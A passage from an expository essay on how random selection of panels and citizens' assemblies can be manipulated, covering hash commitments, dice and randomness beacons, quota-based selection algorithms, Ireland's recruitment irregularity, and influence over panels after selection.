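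Without envelopes, the last party to speak could choose the winner. After hearing 412 and 905, he could say 183 to get his friend, person 500, selected.

With envelopes, one honest party is enough to make the draw fair. Suppose the first two parties conspire to write 412 and 905, which add up to 317 modulo 1,000. The result is then 317 if the third party wrote 0, 318 if she wrote 1, and so on up to 316 if she wrote 999. Each possible result corresponds to exactly one value of her number, so if she picked it at random and the others could not see it, all 1,000 results are equally likely, whatever the others wrote. She should pick it by rolling three ten-sided dice, because if she always writes down her birthday, the other two can choose their numbers to fix the result.

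Parties who are not in the same room can commit to their numbers before revealing them by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, though a superintelligence might find one. Each party publishes its code first and its text later, and everyone checks that the two match.

Two mistakes can ruin this scheme. If the text contains only a number from 0 to 999, a rival can compute all 1,000 codes and find the match, so each party has to add a long string of random characters. A party can also copy another's code without knowing the text behind it, wait for the owner to publish the text, and then publish the same text. If the second party copies the honest one, the result is twice the honest party's number plus the third party's number. Twice any number is even, so the third party alone decides whether the result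 is odd or even, which excludes half the pool. Putting each party's name in the text prevents this.

A more serious weakness is that the last party to open his hash can work out the result before anyone else and, if he dislikes it, refuse to open. Paper envelopes don't have this problem once everyone has handed them over, because anyone can open them, whereas only someone who knows the text behind a hash can open it. If the other parties start again, he gets a second draw. If they leave out his number, he has in effect chosen between 394 and 317. Either way, he has the same advantage as an official who may discard one name and draw again.

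Refusals can also help a faction capture a whole panel. A faction with 30% of a large pool wins a majority on a panel of 15 only about 5% of the time, but if one of its members can force ten fresh draws, it has about a 40% chance of winning a majority in at least one of them. The organiser can fine anyone who refuses, but a rich faction may be willing to pay. Alternatively, each party can divide the text behind its code among several trustees, so that any majority of them can reconstruct it. Nobody can then withhold a number, but a majority of the trustees could read the numbers early.

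### Public dice

Colorado uses dice to choose which ballots officials check by hand after an election. The counties first submit lists of their ballots. People then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a twenty-digit number called a seed. A published formula hashes the seed with 1, then with 2, and so on, and converts each result into a position on the list. Anyone with the seed and the list can repeat the calculation and should get the same ballots. An organiser could select a panel from a list of citizens in the same way.

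The formula makes slightly loaded dice almost harmless. Changing one digit of the seed produces a completely different selection, so a cheat would have to know all twenty digits in advance. Even if every die landed on one face twice as often as it should, the most likely seed would come up about once in 95 trillion draws. In the draft lottery, by contrast, poor mixing directly affected which dates came out.

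The list must be fixed before anyone rolls the dice. An official who can still reorder the names after the roll can try one order after another until the formula produces a panel he likes. If each order has a 5% chance of giving his faction a majority, he has a more than 99% chance of finding one that does within a hundred attempts. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack grinding. The organiser can prevent it by publishing a hash of the list before the roll, which fixes the names and their order without revealing them.

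Observers still have to trust the people who throw the dice. Those who are not in the room also have to trust the video.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes a 512-bit number every minute. An organiser can announce a week ahead that she will use the number published at noon on a given day, so she has no influence over it. But observers have to trust the operator not to choose the number or tell anyone in advance what it will be. Yeoh and colleagues point out that beacons generally offer no proof that a number is freshly generated if everyone running them is corrupt.

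The randomness beacon drand divides trust among several organisations. Each holds part of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each random number. Any group that meets this minimum gets the same number, so one member cannot change the result by refusing to take part. But such a group could also secretly calculate future numbers.

A verifiable random function is simpler, because one person holds the whole key. The keyholder computes a number from some input, such as the name of an election, and anyone can check the calculation. But the key and the input determine the result, so if the keyholder conspires with whoever chooses the input, they can try many inputs and submit the one that gives the result they prefer.

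### Certified and traceable quantum randomness

An ordinary computer cannot prove to a distant observer that it has just generated a number rather than retrieved an old one. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, obtained such evidence from a quantum computer that they treated as untrusted. They sent it random programs over the internet. Each program makes a quantum computer produce a random 56-bit string, with some strings more likely than others in a pattern specific to that program. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to work out each pattern. The quantum computer answered in a little over two seconds on average. If the answers arrive that quickly and fit the patterns, at least some of them must have come from a quantum computer, and nobody could have known those in advance.

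Liu and colleagues collected 30,010 strings and checked 1,522 of them on four supercomputers, a calculation that takes about a day and a half at the combined speed they measured. The strings scored 0.32, above the pass mark of 0.3, on a scale where random guesses score about 0 and a perfect quantum computer about 1. A cheat could have faked many of the strings and still passed, so the test guaranteed only that at least 1,297 were genuine. This was enough to certify 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

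The guarantee assumes that a cheat can only run the programs honestly or simulate them with methods no better than the team's own, using at most four times Frontier's computing power. Against six times that power, the experiment would have certified almost nothing at the same level of confidence. Outsiders also have to trust Liu's team, who chose the programs in secret and timed the replies. The team say these limits rule out immediate practical use.

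Yeoh and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check the test. The programs would come from the latest entry in a blockchain, a public ledger that adds entries at regular intervals, and the quantum computer's owner would have to post the answers on the ledger before a deadline. A cheat could still run the test several times and present the result he prefers, so the proposal requires the user to accept the first valid result after a time fixed in advance. Observers would no longer need to trust whoever sends the programs, but they would have to trust the ledger's timing, and checking the answers would still take a lot of computing power.

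*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public random-number beacon that relies on physics rather than on the difficulty of a calculation. A NIST laboratory in Colorado sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. The stations measure the photons so quickly that no signal, even at the speed of light, could pass between the stations in time. The results show correlations that would be impossible if the outcomes had been fixed beforehand. Observers can therefore confirm, without trusting the photon source, that the outcomes were unpredictable.

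Three parties share the rest of the work. NIST publishes a hash of its measurements, and the University of Colorado checks that they contain enough entropy. The university then commits to using drand's next number to convert the measurements into 512 almost perfectly random bits. It has to accept or reject the measurements before that number appears, so it cannot reject them because it dislikes the result. The parties also include hashes of one another's records in their own, so none of them can easily alter an old record unnoticed. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

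Observers still have to trust the laboratory's measurements of time and distance. They must also assume that its recording equipment is secure and that the measurement settings were chosen independently of the devices being tested.

Theorists are trying to obtain publicly checkable randomness from a single untrusted quantum device. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) aims to do this without the unproven conjecture behind an earlier scheme, which Yeoh and colleagues say today's quantum computers cannot run. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) describes a complete randomness beacon, with a security proof that treats the hash function as perfectly random. The beacon is comparable to an ideal one except for a small, unavoidable loss of entropy.

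Even a small loss of entropy can matter when the beacon selects a panel. An operator who generates twenty numbers and publishes his favourite reduces the entropy by less than five bits. But if each number has a 5% chance of giving his faction a majority, he has a 64% chance of finding one that does.

### Who can check a draw

Anyone in the room can follow a physical draw. American federal courts used to assign judges with a deck of cards, each with a judge's name on it. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, the clerk shuffled the deck, then took the top card each time a new case arrived. But the order was fixed once the clerk stopped shuffling, so a clerk who looked at the next card could have told a friend when to file.

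Physical draws of names also work badly for large pools. American officials failed to mix 366 capsules, and putting ten million names in a bowl would be impractical. Drawing digits avoids this problem, because seven ten-sided dice can pick one person from a numbered list of ten million. A panel of 100 would require about 700 rolls, which a crowd could watch in an afternoon. Using twenty rolls and a formula is quicker, but most people would have to rely on someone else to check the calculation.

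A digital draw with a published seed, formula and list can handle a pool of any size, and people anywhere can check it years later. Few citizens will check, but one programmer who gets a different result can show everyone else the discrepancy. Nobody outside the organisation can check a draw made by secret software such as Tipton's, and few can afford the supercomputers needed to verify Liu's experiment. After a computer prepares a list of possible panels, some organisers of citizens' assemblies pick one with a physical draw.

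The person who throws the dice could still cheat, which is why Athens chose its ticket-hanger and Venice its ballot boy at the last minute. Alternatively, three rivals can each throw one die at the same moment, add the results and keep the last digit. The digit is random if at least one throw is fair, and nobody can refuse to reveal a number because the dice are already on the table.

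## Selecting a citizens' assembly from volunteers

Even a perfect draw from a complete register gives a representative panel only if the people drawn agree to serve. Courts can compel jurors to attend, but organisers of citizens' assemblies usually have to ask, and most people decline. Organisers therefore start by inviting a large random sample of residents, and those who accept form the pool. A computer program, called the selection algorithm, then picks a panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas.

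A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members with some characteristic. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel in Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. The panel would also include 30 to 36 graduates. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas.

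### Who accepts an invitation

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, invited 30,000 households and got fewer than 2,000 volunteers for its 110 places, a response rate of about 6%. In ten real selections that de Azevedo and Gölz list, organisers had between two and sixteen volunteers for each place. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, expect volunteers to be older and more educated than the population.

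Reaching a random sample of residents can be difficult. Gölz, Maly and colleagues explain in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that each German municipality keeps its own residents' contact details, so organisers have to pick a limited number of cities first. Everyone should still have the same chance of an invitation. One way to achieve this is to make each city's chance of being picked proportional to its population, then send the same number of letters to every city picked.

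Random invitations protect against a sponsor who has groomed one candidate, since that person will probably never be invited. They are a much weaker defence against a movement with many members. Suppose 5% of adults belong to a movement that tells its members to accept any invitation, and 4% of everyone else accepts. If 10,000 people are invited, about 500 members and 380 others will volunteer, so the movement will have 57% of the pool. It would win a majority on a randomly drawn panel of 100 about nine times in ten. Quotas for age and education would not prevent this if the movement had members of every age and level of education.

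### How a volunteer can gain by lying

Volunteers report their own characteristics, and under quotas a false report can improve a volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose a panel needs one rural and one urban member, and the pool holds one rural and nine urban volunteers. The rural volunteer is certain of a seat, while each urban volunteer has a 1/9 chance. If one urban volunteer claims to be rural, the algorithm chooses between two apparently rural people, and his chance rises to 1/2.

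His lie also halves the honest rural volunteer's chance of selection. Half the time, the panel will be two city-dwellers, although its records will show that it met the quotas. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) examine all three effects in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*: a liar can improve his own chance, reduce someone else's, or take seats from another group.

No algorithm could have prevented the lie from working here, because every valid panel needs exactly one person from the rural group. A larger pool helps more than a different algorithm. With ten rural and 90 urban volunteers, the same lie raises the liar's chance from 1/90 to only 1/11.

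Organisers told the computer scientists Carmel Baharav and Bailey Flanigan that people do lie on these forms. According to their paper *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), liars tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, which usually have few volunteers, and prefer characteristics that are hard to check. They seem to act alone, though Baharav and Flanigan think this may change if assemblies become more important. These anecdotes cover only people whom somebody suspected, so they are little help in estimating how many others lied successfully.

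### Choosing among the valid panels

When a pool allows many valid panels, the algorithm must assign each one a probability. Volunteers usually cannot all have an equal chance, because those from scarce groups have to be chosen more often. Algorithms differ in how they spread this inequality.

A slightly larger example shows the differences. A panel of four must have two urban and two rural members, and two of the four must be graduates. The pool has 40 people: 19 urban graduates, 10 urban non-graduates, 10 rural graduates and one rural non-graduate. Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas. One has two urban non-graduates and two rural graduates, and the other has one person of each type. An urban graduate can therefore serve only alongside the one rural non-graduate.

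The table shows the chances of selection under four algorithms. The last column gives the chance for an urban graduate who claims to be a rural non-graduate, so that group appears to have two members.

| Algorithm | The rural non-graduate | Each honest urban graduate | An urban graduate who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 5.3% | 64% |
| Minimax | 18% | 1.0% on average | 17% |
| Goldilocks | 44% | 2.3% | 30% |
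| Maximum entropy | 48% | 2.5% | 34% |

**Leximin** makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The urban graduates have the lowest chances here, and the only way to raise them is to put the rural non-graduate on every panel. Organisers use Leximin widely because it is good for the volunteers least likely to be chosen, but it does not limit how high the other probabilities go. If no real rural non-graduate had volunteered, an urban graduate who claimed to be one would be certain of a seat, even in a pool a hundred times larger.

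**Minimax** makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. This leaves a liar little to gain, but the algorithm ignores low probabilities. In the example, the 19 urban graduates share a total chance of 18%. Minimax ranks an even split no higher than giving one of them the full 18% and the others nothing. Baharav and Flanigan tested it on nine real pools, and in eight of them it left at least one volunteer with practically no chance.

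**Goldilocks**, which Baharav and Flanigan designed, penalises both extremes. It chooses the probabilities that minimise

max/avg + γ · avg/min

where max, avg and min are the highest, average and lowest selection probabilities in the pool. The number γ sets how much weight low probabilities get, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1. In the example the average is 10%. Goldilocks settles on a highest chance of 44% and a lowest of 2.3%, so the luckiest volunteer is about 4.4 times above the average and the unluckiest about 4.4 times below it.

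Baharav and Flanigan also prove a limit on what liars can gain under Goldilocks. If c people in a pool of n coordinate their lies, none of them can raise his own chance of selection by more than order √c/n. "Of order" means that the true limit is some constant times this figure, so the figure shows how the limit shrinks as the pool grows, not the actual probability. Under Leximin, the gain can be of order c/n. If a tenth of the volunteers are liars, making the pool a hundred times larger reduces the Goldilocks limit tenfold but does not reduce the possible gain under Leximin.

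The proof holds even if the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's answers and can claim any characteristics they like. But it requires every honest volunteer to fit on at least one valid panel, and every combination of characteristics in the pool to have many members. If the rarest combination has only n_min members, the limit is the larger of √c/n and 1/(n_min − c), again up to a constant. Real pools with 20 to 30 quotas often contain combinations that only one or two people share, and the proof doesn't guarantee the √c/n limit for those pools.

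Goldilocks did better on the nine real pools than its theoretical guarantees. In seven of them, its highest and lowest selection probabilities were each within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve for that probability alone. Leximin's highest probability was up to three and a half times the lowest achievable value.

**Maximum entropy**, which de Azevedo and Gölz proposed in April 2026, makes every valid panel equally likely. The principle is easy to understand: organisers draw the required number of people at random, check whether they meet the quotas, and start again if they don't. In the example, the rural non-graduate sits on 1,900 of the 3,925 valid panels, so he has a 48% chance of being selected.

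Drawing panels until one happened to meet 30 quotas would take far too long, so the program goes through the pool one person at a time. It calculates how many valid panels remain possible with that person and how many without him. If three-quarters of the remaining panels include him, it selects him with a probability of 3/4. The program runs out of memory if it tracks every quota this way, so it tracks only the difficult ones and discards any panel that breaks the others. De Azevedo and Gölz tried it on 86 real selections with a limit of 20 minutes each, and it produced a panel in 78. The other eight selections all had quotas on at least eight characteristics.

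Maximum entropy gives volunteers less equal chances than Leximin does. Across 47 real cases, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a median chance of 0.8%, against 5.2% under Leximin. But maximum entropy has two advantages against manipulation. The quotas alone determine how likely each panel is, so the programmer has nothing to adjust. It can also pick any valid panel, whereas the usual software for Leximin and Goldilocks chooses among relatively few, so a briber finds it harder to guess who will sit together. De Azevedo and Gölz can also draw as randomly as possible while giving each volunteer the same chance as under Leximin or Goldilocks, but their program managed this in only about half of the 86 cases.

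The choice of algorithm may matter less than the quotas. Under each of Leximin, Goldilocks and maximum entropy, some volunteer was virtually certain of a seat in at least half of those 47 cases. Some quotas are so hard to fill that the few volunteers who can fill them must serve. Anyone who knows which characteristics are scarce can then predict part of the panel, or get a seat by falsely claiming one of them. Wider quotas, or fewer of them, would reduce the reward for lying under any algorithm.

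### A public lottery over prepared panels

Most volunteers cannot check a selection algorithm, so some organisers carry out the last random step in public. The software prepares a list of 1,000 valid panels, numbered from 000 to 999, and the organiser publishes it without names. A volunteer who appears on 90 of the panels can see that he has a 9% chance of being selected. The organiser then draws three digits in front of an audience, using balls or dice, and the panel with that number serves.

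The software has to adjust each volunteer's chance to a multiple of one in a thousand. Baharav and Flanigan found that this hardly changed the highest and lowest probabilities under Goldilocks. The adjustment works less well for maximum entropy, because no list of 1,000 can represent an enormous number of equally likely panels. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that with 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, everyone's chance will almost certainly be within 2.5 percentage points of the correct figure. For a panel of 50, the average chance is only 5%, so an error of that size would be large.

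The lottery proves that nobody chose among the 1,000 panels, but not that the list of panels was drawn up fairly. Suppose a 15-member panel is drawn from a pool of 150 volunteers, 45 of whom are friends of the organiser. In a fair draw, his friends would win a majority about once in 20 attempts. But he could write a list that includes every volunteer exactly 100 times and gives his friends eight of the 15 seats on 562 of the panels. Any volunteer who checked the list would find his own name on the expected 10% of panels, yet the organiser's friends would have a 56% chance of winning a majority.

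An auditor could detect this by rerunning the software with the same pool and the same publicly generated random seed. The pool contains personal information, so the organiser would have to give a few trusted auditors access to it rather than publish it. Without such an audit, the public draw might even do harm by making a rigged list look fair.

### Dropouts and alternates

Months can pass between selection and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or fail to turn up. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, those with the least education and those without permanent housing dropped out at unusually high rates. The quotas had protected many of these groups, so withdrawals partly restore the imbalance that the algorithm corrected.

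Organisers prepare for dropouts by choosing alternates. Some select a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others invite extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. Assos and colleagues offer a more systematic method. They use past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and find the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In their tests, this method gave better representation than the usual ones and needed fewer alternates.

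But their method does not choose alternates by lottery. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) point out that the algorithm always picks the best set of alternates if there is a single best one, and that in real data it often guaranteed the selection of particular volunteers. They propose instead drawing a panel that can withstand dropouts, with a minimum and a maximum on each volunteer's chance of selection. The new method allows for wrong estimates and for members who drop out together, for example because of bad weather. Tighter limits on the chance of selection make the remaining panel meet its quotas less accurately.

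A vacancy also reopens the selection, so an outsider who scares off one member gets another chance to influence who fills the seat. Calling alternates in an order fixed by lot would leave the organiser no discretion, but the next person on the list might be an elderly graduate when the panel has just lost a young non-graduate. The organiser could instead publish a rule beforehand for matching alternates to vacancies, and settle ties by lot.

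### Replacement members in Ireland

The polling company RED C recruited the ordinary members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018. The Assembly had 99 ordinary members, and its *Selection of Members* page records that 53 were replaced after the first meeting.

RED C recruited members door to door instead of using an algorithm to select them from a pool. It picked small areas of the country at random and sent an interviewer to each with quotas for sex, age and social class. The interviewer started at a random address, called at houses at a fixed interval and chose one person at random in each household. People could not apply to join, which made it hard for a campaign to flood the Assembly with volunteers. But the procedure relied on interviewers to follow the instructions while working alone.

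One recruiter did not follow the proper procedure. The Citizens' Assembly's *Statement from the Citizens Assembly* explains that 13 new members joined before the January 2018 meeting, and that this recruiter had found seven of them by telephone, through friends and family. Three other recruiters found the remaining six properly. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* adds that the Assembly had agreed to pay recruiters more for this search because it was late and complicated. Haste over Christmas seems a likelier explanation than a plot, but someone who wanted to plant members could have used the same method.

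The Assembly's secretariat discovered the problem through a random check on how members had been recruited. Checking members' ages and occupations would probably not have revealed it, since a recruiter's acquaintances can fill a quota as well as strangers can. RED C then audited all its recruitment for the Assembly and suspended the recruiter, according to The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process*. The Assembly removed the seven members and published the audit.

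The seven had already voted at a meeting on how Ireland should hold referendums. The chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, decided that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. On one of them, 51% had supported holding a vote over several days. That is a margin of about two votes in a body of 99, so seven improperly chosen members could easily have decided the result. Laffoy promised parliament full details in the Assembly's report.

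She was satisfied that the incident was isolated and had not affected the Assembly's earlier work, including its recommendations on abortion. The seven had attended only the January meeting, so they had not voted on those recommendations. But the assurance that no other recruiter had broken the rules rested largely on an audit by the recruiters' own employer. A spokesperson for the Pro Life Campaign called for a thorough investigation of the Assembly, including its recruitment.

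### Who still has discretion

The people who set the quotas have the most influence. Suppose 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a proposal. A panel of 100 with 33 graduates, in line with the population, would have a majority in favour about 45% of the time. If the organiser reserved 50 places for graduates instead, that would rise to about 83%, even if every later step were honest. Quotas that follow the census make this kind of manipulation harder, but someone still has to decide which characteristics count. Political opinion is often the most relevant characteristic, but it is also one of the easiest for volunteers to lie about.

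Sometimes no panel drawn from the volunteers can meet every quota, so the organiser has to relax some of them. The website on which de Azevedo and Gölz plan to offer their algorithm will show organisers which quotas are hard to meet so that they can adjust them. But a dishonest organiser could look at the volunteers and relax whichever quota helps his friends. He would have less room to do so if, before sending the invitations, he had to announce the order in which he would relax the quotas.

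Whoever writes the invitation influences who volunteers. A letter that names a controversial subject will probably attract people who already have strong views about it, while an offer of pay and childcare makes it easier for others to accept. Quotas cannot fully correct for this. They can ensure that the panel has enough young non-graduates, but all of them will still be people who found the invitation appealing.

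The person who runs the selection software can alter the list of volunteers, choose the algorithm, or run it repeatedly and keep the result he prefers. An organiser can prevent most of this by committing to the program, the quotas and the pool before a public draw produces the random seed. He would also need to check some of the volunteers' answers against official records, because an auditor who reruns the program with false answers will get the same panel and will not detect the error.

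## Influence on the panel after the draw

An attacker can still influence an honestly selected panel once it meets, by approaching the members or the few people who decide what the members read, discuss and vote on.

### Approaching the members or their advisers

Bribing a panel is risky because it usually takes several bribes. Suppose a panel of 15 decides by simple majority, and anyone who receives an offer has a 20% chance of reporting it. An attacker who starts with no supporters must approach at least eight members, and the chance that all eight keep quiet is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If he instead bribes only the official who writes the briefing papers, the chance of going unreported is 80%. Threats cost less than bribes, and a frightened member may be less willing to report them.

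An attacker may not have to make an offer. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, describe how this could work in a legislature chosen by lot. A wealthy trade group gets a reputation for giving former legislators well-paid jobs. Later legislators see this and expect a similar reward for voting in the group's favour, but nobody can prove that a bargain took place.

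Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes choose the result without influencing anyone's opinion. Suppose a panel of 15 has to decide whether to close a chemical plant, restrict it or leave it alone. Five members prefer closing to restricting and restricting to leaving it alone. Another five prefer restricting, then leaving it alone, then closing. The last five want to leave it alone, but would rather close it than pay for restrictions they think won't work. In two-way votes, closing beats restricting, restricting beats leaving it alone, and leaving it alone beats closing, each by ten to five. If the chair puts closing against restricting first and the winner against leaving it alone, the plant is left alone. If she starts with restricting against leaving it alone, and puts the winner against closing, the plant closes.

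Letting many people put options on the agenda would weaken this power. Under the scheme in the draft paper discussed in *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, any elected legislator could propose a bill, and juries of 500 to 1,000 people would choose among the bills. The juries would also choose the moderators who run their discussions, because a biased moderator could otherwise decide who speaks, when to move on and what goes into the summary.

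The briefing may influence members' views more than the discussion does. A 2003 study of an Australian panel by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, cited in the draft, found that members' views changed more while they were receiving information than during discussion, although discussion also had an effect. James Fishkin, who surveys random samples of citizens before and after they deliberate, says his experiments show that discussion is essential. But a commenter on the draft believes Fishkin's comparison group received only printed information. If so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of hearing speakers in person.

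Briefings are meant to let people change their minds as they learn, so none of this is evidence of manipulation. It does show that a manipulator should concentrate on the briefing. Suppose each member of a panel of 101 would have a 40% chance of supporting a proposal after a balanced briefing. If they vote independently, the proposal wins a majority about 2% of the time. A slanted briefing that raises each member's chance to 55% raises the proposal's chance to about 84%. A larger panel would make the slanted briefing even more effective, just as it helps an attacker who has won over most of the pool.

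### Bagg's citizen oversight juries

Bagg bases his case for sortition on the difference between tasks that need a long briefing and tasks that don't. A lottery closes the three channels of influence he identifies: the choice of officials, their career hopes and the blind spots of their political class. He adds that political views are less central to most people's identity than to a politician's, so new information is more likely to change their minds.

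A legislature chosen by lot would have these advantages too, but Bagg thinks that manipulation would probably outweigh them. Legislation has no fixed subject, and every law competes with others for money and attention. He estimates that even very gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. During those years they would make political friends, join factions and start to think about their careers. If they served for only a few months, they would have to rely on the people who trained them, and lobbyists would try very hard to influence those trainers.

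Bagg considers two solutions and rejects both. The first is to give each legislature a single issue, such as health or farming, so that members have less to learn. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide money between health and farming, and Bagg expects the organisers to do this out of public view. The second is to pair a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. He prefers this because the parties would at least argue about the agenda publicly, but he thinks inexperienced members would mostly take their opinions from those parties.

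Bagg's own proposal is the citizen oversight jury, which would check officials' decisions for signs of capture. It would sit for a few days or weeks at most, and service would be compulsory to avoid the bias of relying on volunteers. The jurors would hear from advocates for each side, then answer one yes-or-no question using a standard that the law had set in advance. Bagg wants these advocates to be openly partisan, because jurors can discount what they hear from someone whose interest they know, while a supposedly neutral expert can hide an interest from them.

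An outside group could appeal to a jury, or the law could require a jury for every decision above a certain size, such as a large merger or defence contract. Lawmakers would choose the standard to suit the case. To overturn a defence contract, the challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor had manipulated officials. To stop a merger, they might only have to show that it would harm the public in some way. The jury could cancel the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for review.

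Bagg thinks jurors can answer such questions without first agreeing on what the public interest is. For example, they can see that a telecommunications company should not have bribed the auctioneer in a sale of radio frequencies, even if they don't know which kind of auction would raise the most money.

The narrow task leaves some power with the people who define it. The burden of proof determines which side benefits when the jurors are confused. Under the strict standard for defence contracts, a corrupt contractor only has to make the evidence hard to follow, not convince anyone that he is innocent. A company could also split one large contract into several small ones to stay below the threshold for automatic review.

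Partisan advocates protect the jury only if they are about equally good. A small consumer group may not match a telecommunications company's lawyers, so the state would probably have to pay for the weaker side. Bagg mentions reimbursing successful challengers, but a group that cannot afford to lose might still not bring a case. It would be harder still to find an advocate who could match a superintelligence. The two sides may also share an interest in keeping something from the jury. For example, if two rival contractors have both bribed officials, neither will want to mention the bribes.

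Bagg is most worried that another body with power to block decisions would obstruct reforms. This is a serious problem in ordinary politics, but it matters less for an overseer whose main job is to stop something dangerous, as long as the status quo is reasonably safe.

### The dispute over lawmaking by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go much further than Bagg and abolish elections. In an essay quoted on the blog Equality by Lot (*Alexander Guerrero*, 2014), he argues that modern policy is too complex for voters to hold politicians to account and that powerful interests can easily capture elections. He proposes replacing the general legislature with many single-issue legislatures, all chosen by lot. Landa and Pevnick quote another of his arguments, that advertising can make voters like a candidate but gives a randomly chosen citizen little guidance on how to write a particular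 law.

Landa and Pevnick reply that a rich group would change its methods. It could pay to spread a broad ideology through the whole population, then lobby whoever won the lottery. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, similarly asks why members would not arrive with opinions that powerful interests had already shaped. Guerrero hopes that a learning phase, in which members hear from experts, advocates and people affected by the issue, will correct this. His defence therefore depends heavily on the stage that Bagg thinks is easiest to manipulate.

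Landa and Pevnick's main objection is that members chosen by lot are less accountable than elected politicians. Politicians who want to keep their seats have to limit the favours they do for wealthy friends, because voters may notice. A member chosen by lot will leave at the end of the term however he votes, so he has less to lose by selling his influence. Members could also vote themselves generous salaries and pensions, because even a panel that closely resembles the population has different interests from it on those questions.

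Athens dealt with this problem by auditing its officials and punishing them severely. Landa and Pevnick doubt that a modern state could do the same with volunteers. Cautious people would refuse to serve under threat of punishment, and their replacements, even if matched for age, sex and education, would probably be bolder and more ambitious. The state could make service compulsory, but Landa and Pevnick think that forcing people to be legislators and then punishing them for mistakes restricts their freedom too much, and they compare it to *The Hunger Games*. A few days on an oversight jury would be a much smaller burden, and many countries already require jury service.

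In *Against Lottocracy*, Umbers (2018) doubts that lotteries would improve political outcomes and argues that they would create objectionable inequalities. According to *Umbers* (2019), a critical summary on Equality by Lot, he expects inexperienced members to be easy to lobby. He also points out that elections give politicians a reason to find out what citizens want and to perform at least adequately. The summary replies that elections are oligarchic by nature and do not turn popular wishes into policy.

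The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that such a system would have everyone outside the panel defer to the panel. As Landa and Pevnick describe her view, most citizens would not know whether they could accept the reasons for the laws they live under. This would also make capture harder to notice, because people who accept a panel's conclusions on trust will accept those of a manipulated panel too.

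Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours lawmaking by lot, answers the worry that experts will control citizens chosen this way by pointing to parliaments. Elected members also rely on specialists and lobbyists to write laws, yet people still regard the members as the authors. She thinks citizens can rely on experts without giving up control, as long as the citizens can question and overrule them.

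No modern country has replaced its elections with lotteries, so both sides are making predictions. Citizens' assemblies provide limited evidence because most only give advice, which makes them hardly worth corrupting. Landa and Pevnick also discount the assembly that recommended a new voting system for British Columbia in 2004. It had more power than most, but it is not obvious in advance who will gain or lose from a new voting system, so few people had a strong reason to interfere.

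The critics have a good case against a permanent legislature with wide powers, but their argument about re-election is much weaker against a jury that answers one question and then disbands. Voters could hardly judge each juror's record, and a juror who hoped to serve again would have a reason to please whoever could arrange it.

Landa and Pevnick would give panels some influence but no binding power, because the more authority a panel has, the more it is worth capturing. They make the same point about proposals for a randomly selected chamber beside an elected one, such as Gastil and Wright's in *Legislature by Lot*. The new chamber would need considerable power to fix the faults of elections, and that power would attract lobbyists. An overseer needs authority to stop anything, so it cannot avoid this problem by giving its authority up. Bagg's option of letting a jury order a further review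 is a compromise, although an attacker could then try to capture the reviewers.

### The French climate convention

France tested some of these predictions in 2019, when it asked 150 people chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. The Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven main sessions over nine months and cost €6.7 million. President Macron had promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government, so outsiders had more reason to try to influence the convention than they would an ordinary advisory panel.

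About thirty social scientists observed the convention's meetings and surveyed its members. Their report, *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), finds that the governance committee, which organised the convention, had "significant framing effects" on its deliberations. The prime minister had named the committee's two chairs, who then appointed 13 others. The committee divided the convention's members into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. All five topics concerned the demand for energy, and this choice of topics was enough to make the convention largely ignore how France should produce energy, including the role of nuclear power.

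Experts could also influence the text. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers put them into legal language. The members then continued from the rewritten version. After reading the first six pages of a 34-page draft, members of the housing group complained that it contained obligations and penalties that had not come from them. They took their objections to the experts, who corrected the draft. Members with less time or confidence might have accepted the additions.

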